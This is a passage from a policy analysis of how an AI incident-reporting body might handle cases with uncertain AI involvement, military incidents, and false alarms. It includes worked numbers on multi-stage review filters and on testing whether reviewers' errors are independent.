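Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men in November 2025. Gomez and colleagues found no public evidence that AI was involved and noted that the doctor already knew some toxicology. But WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that he used ChatGPT and search engines for research.

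That doesn't show that ChatGPT made a difference. According to The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot*, investigators found that a handler in Pakistan had sent him instructions over Telegram. The investigators' statement on the charges, as reported in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, does not mention AI. The doctor's chat records could settle this, but probably only OpenAI and the investigators have them.

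"Discard" is therefore the wrong outcome for a case with an unknown cause. The rule already allows an incident to be kept provisionally while confidence about AI's role is low, and the researchers ask whether the rule needs a formal "hold for investigation" status. Another Indian case supports the idea. *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an allegation that one of the people accused of the November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort had consulted ChatGPT. The allegation became public only with the charges six months later, by which time a body that had discarded the case would have had to remember to reopen it.

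The military case was the most severe of the ten. The Israeli army reportedly used the AI systems Lavender and The Gospel to identify people and select targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each of 37,000 targets. The army disputes this description. The researchers estimated the harm at Level 5, the highest, but discarded the case because it was military. This contradicts their paper's description of the scope criterion as excluding no field.

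There are practical reasons to exclude military incidents, since a civilian body would struggle to get the data and could not order an army to change its methods. But it could still keep a record. One of the four linked Russian incidents involved a military intelligence server, and the researchers kept it in the cluster because its output reached commercial AI systems. They suggest a "refer out" outcome for severe military cases, which would at least be recorded to help spot patterns.

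### The arithmetic of false alarms

A body that holds and refers more cases has to sort more reports, and if its remit is wide, most of those reports will be harmless. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this affects its alerts.

Suppose a body with a wide remit receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 20 are precursors, or early signs of a disaster. Its filter catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports. A body with a narrow remit uses the same filter on only 500 reports, which include 12 of the 20 precursors. In the last column, everything the wide body's filter flags also gets a second, independent review with the same error rates.

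| | Wide intake, one filter | Narrow intake, one filter | Wide intake, two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real precursors received | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Real precursors flagged | 18 | about 11 | about 16 |
| False alarms | about 200 | about 10 | about 4 |
| Total alerts | about 218 | about 21 | about 20 |

With one filter, the wide body finds more of the real precursors than the narrow body does, but only about one in 12 of its alerts is real. An official who receives four false alarms a week will probably stop reading the alerts. About half of the narrow body's alerts are real, but it misses nine of the 20 precursors, eight of which it never received.

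The second review gives officials about as many alerts as the narrow body would, and four in five are real. It adds little reading, because the second reviewers see only 218 reports. Most of the work is still the first sorting of 10,000 reports, which is 20 times the narrow body's load. A body with a wide remit can therefore produce a short, reliable list of alerts if its founders fund sorting in separate stages.

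AI companies already work this way. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast automated filters that screen every exchange with a model, and slower, more thorough ones that check what the fast filters flag. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts flagged about 1.9% of them before a closer review, which is close to the invented 2%. A filter that has to judge written reports might do much worse, as WHO's questions did when Edelstein and colleagues tested them, although they used notable events, not routine reports.

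### Why a second review may not be independent

The example assumes that the second reviewers' mistakes are independent of the filter's. In practice, the 200 false alarms that reach them are the harmless reports that look most like real precursors, so they are harder to judge than the average report. If the reviewers wrongly passed half of them instead of 2%, officials would receive about 116 alerts, and only one in seven would be real.

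Reviewers are likely to repeat a colleague's mistake if they read the same text, use the same definitions and know that the colleague has already flagged the report. American intelligence repeated Israel's mistake before the 1973 war. Two AI filters built on the same model may also miss the same incidents.

A second review gains more from new evidence than from having a different person read the same report. The second reviewers could phone the person who filed the report, as NASA's analysts do, ask the company for its logs, or compare the report with what the affected organisation saw. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so human reports can reveal what software misses.

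A body could test its reviewers by mixing a random sample of reports that the filter had rejected with those it had flagged, without telling the reviewers which were which. The sample would show how often the filter and the reviewers made the same mistakes. It would have to be large, because at the rates in the example only two of the roughly 9,800 rejected reports would be real precursors. Adding invented reports of known precursors would be a quicker check.
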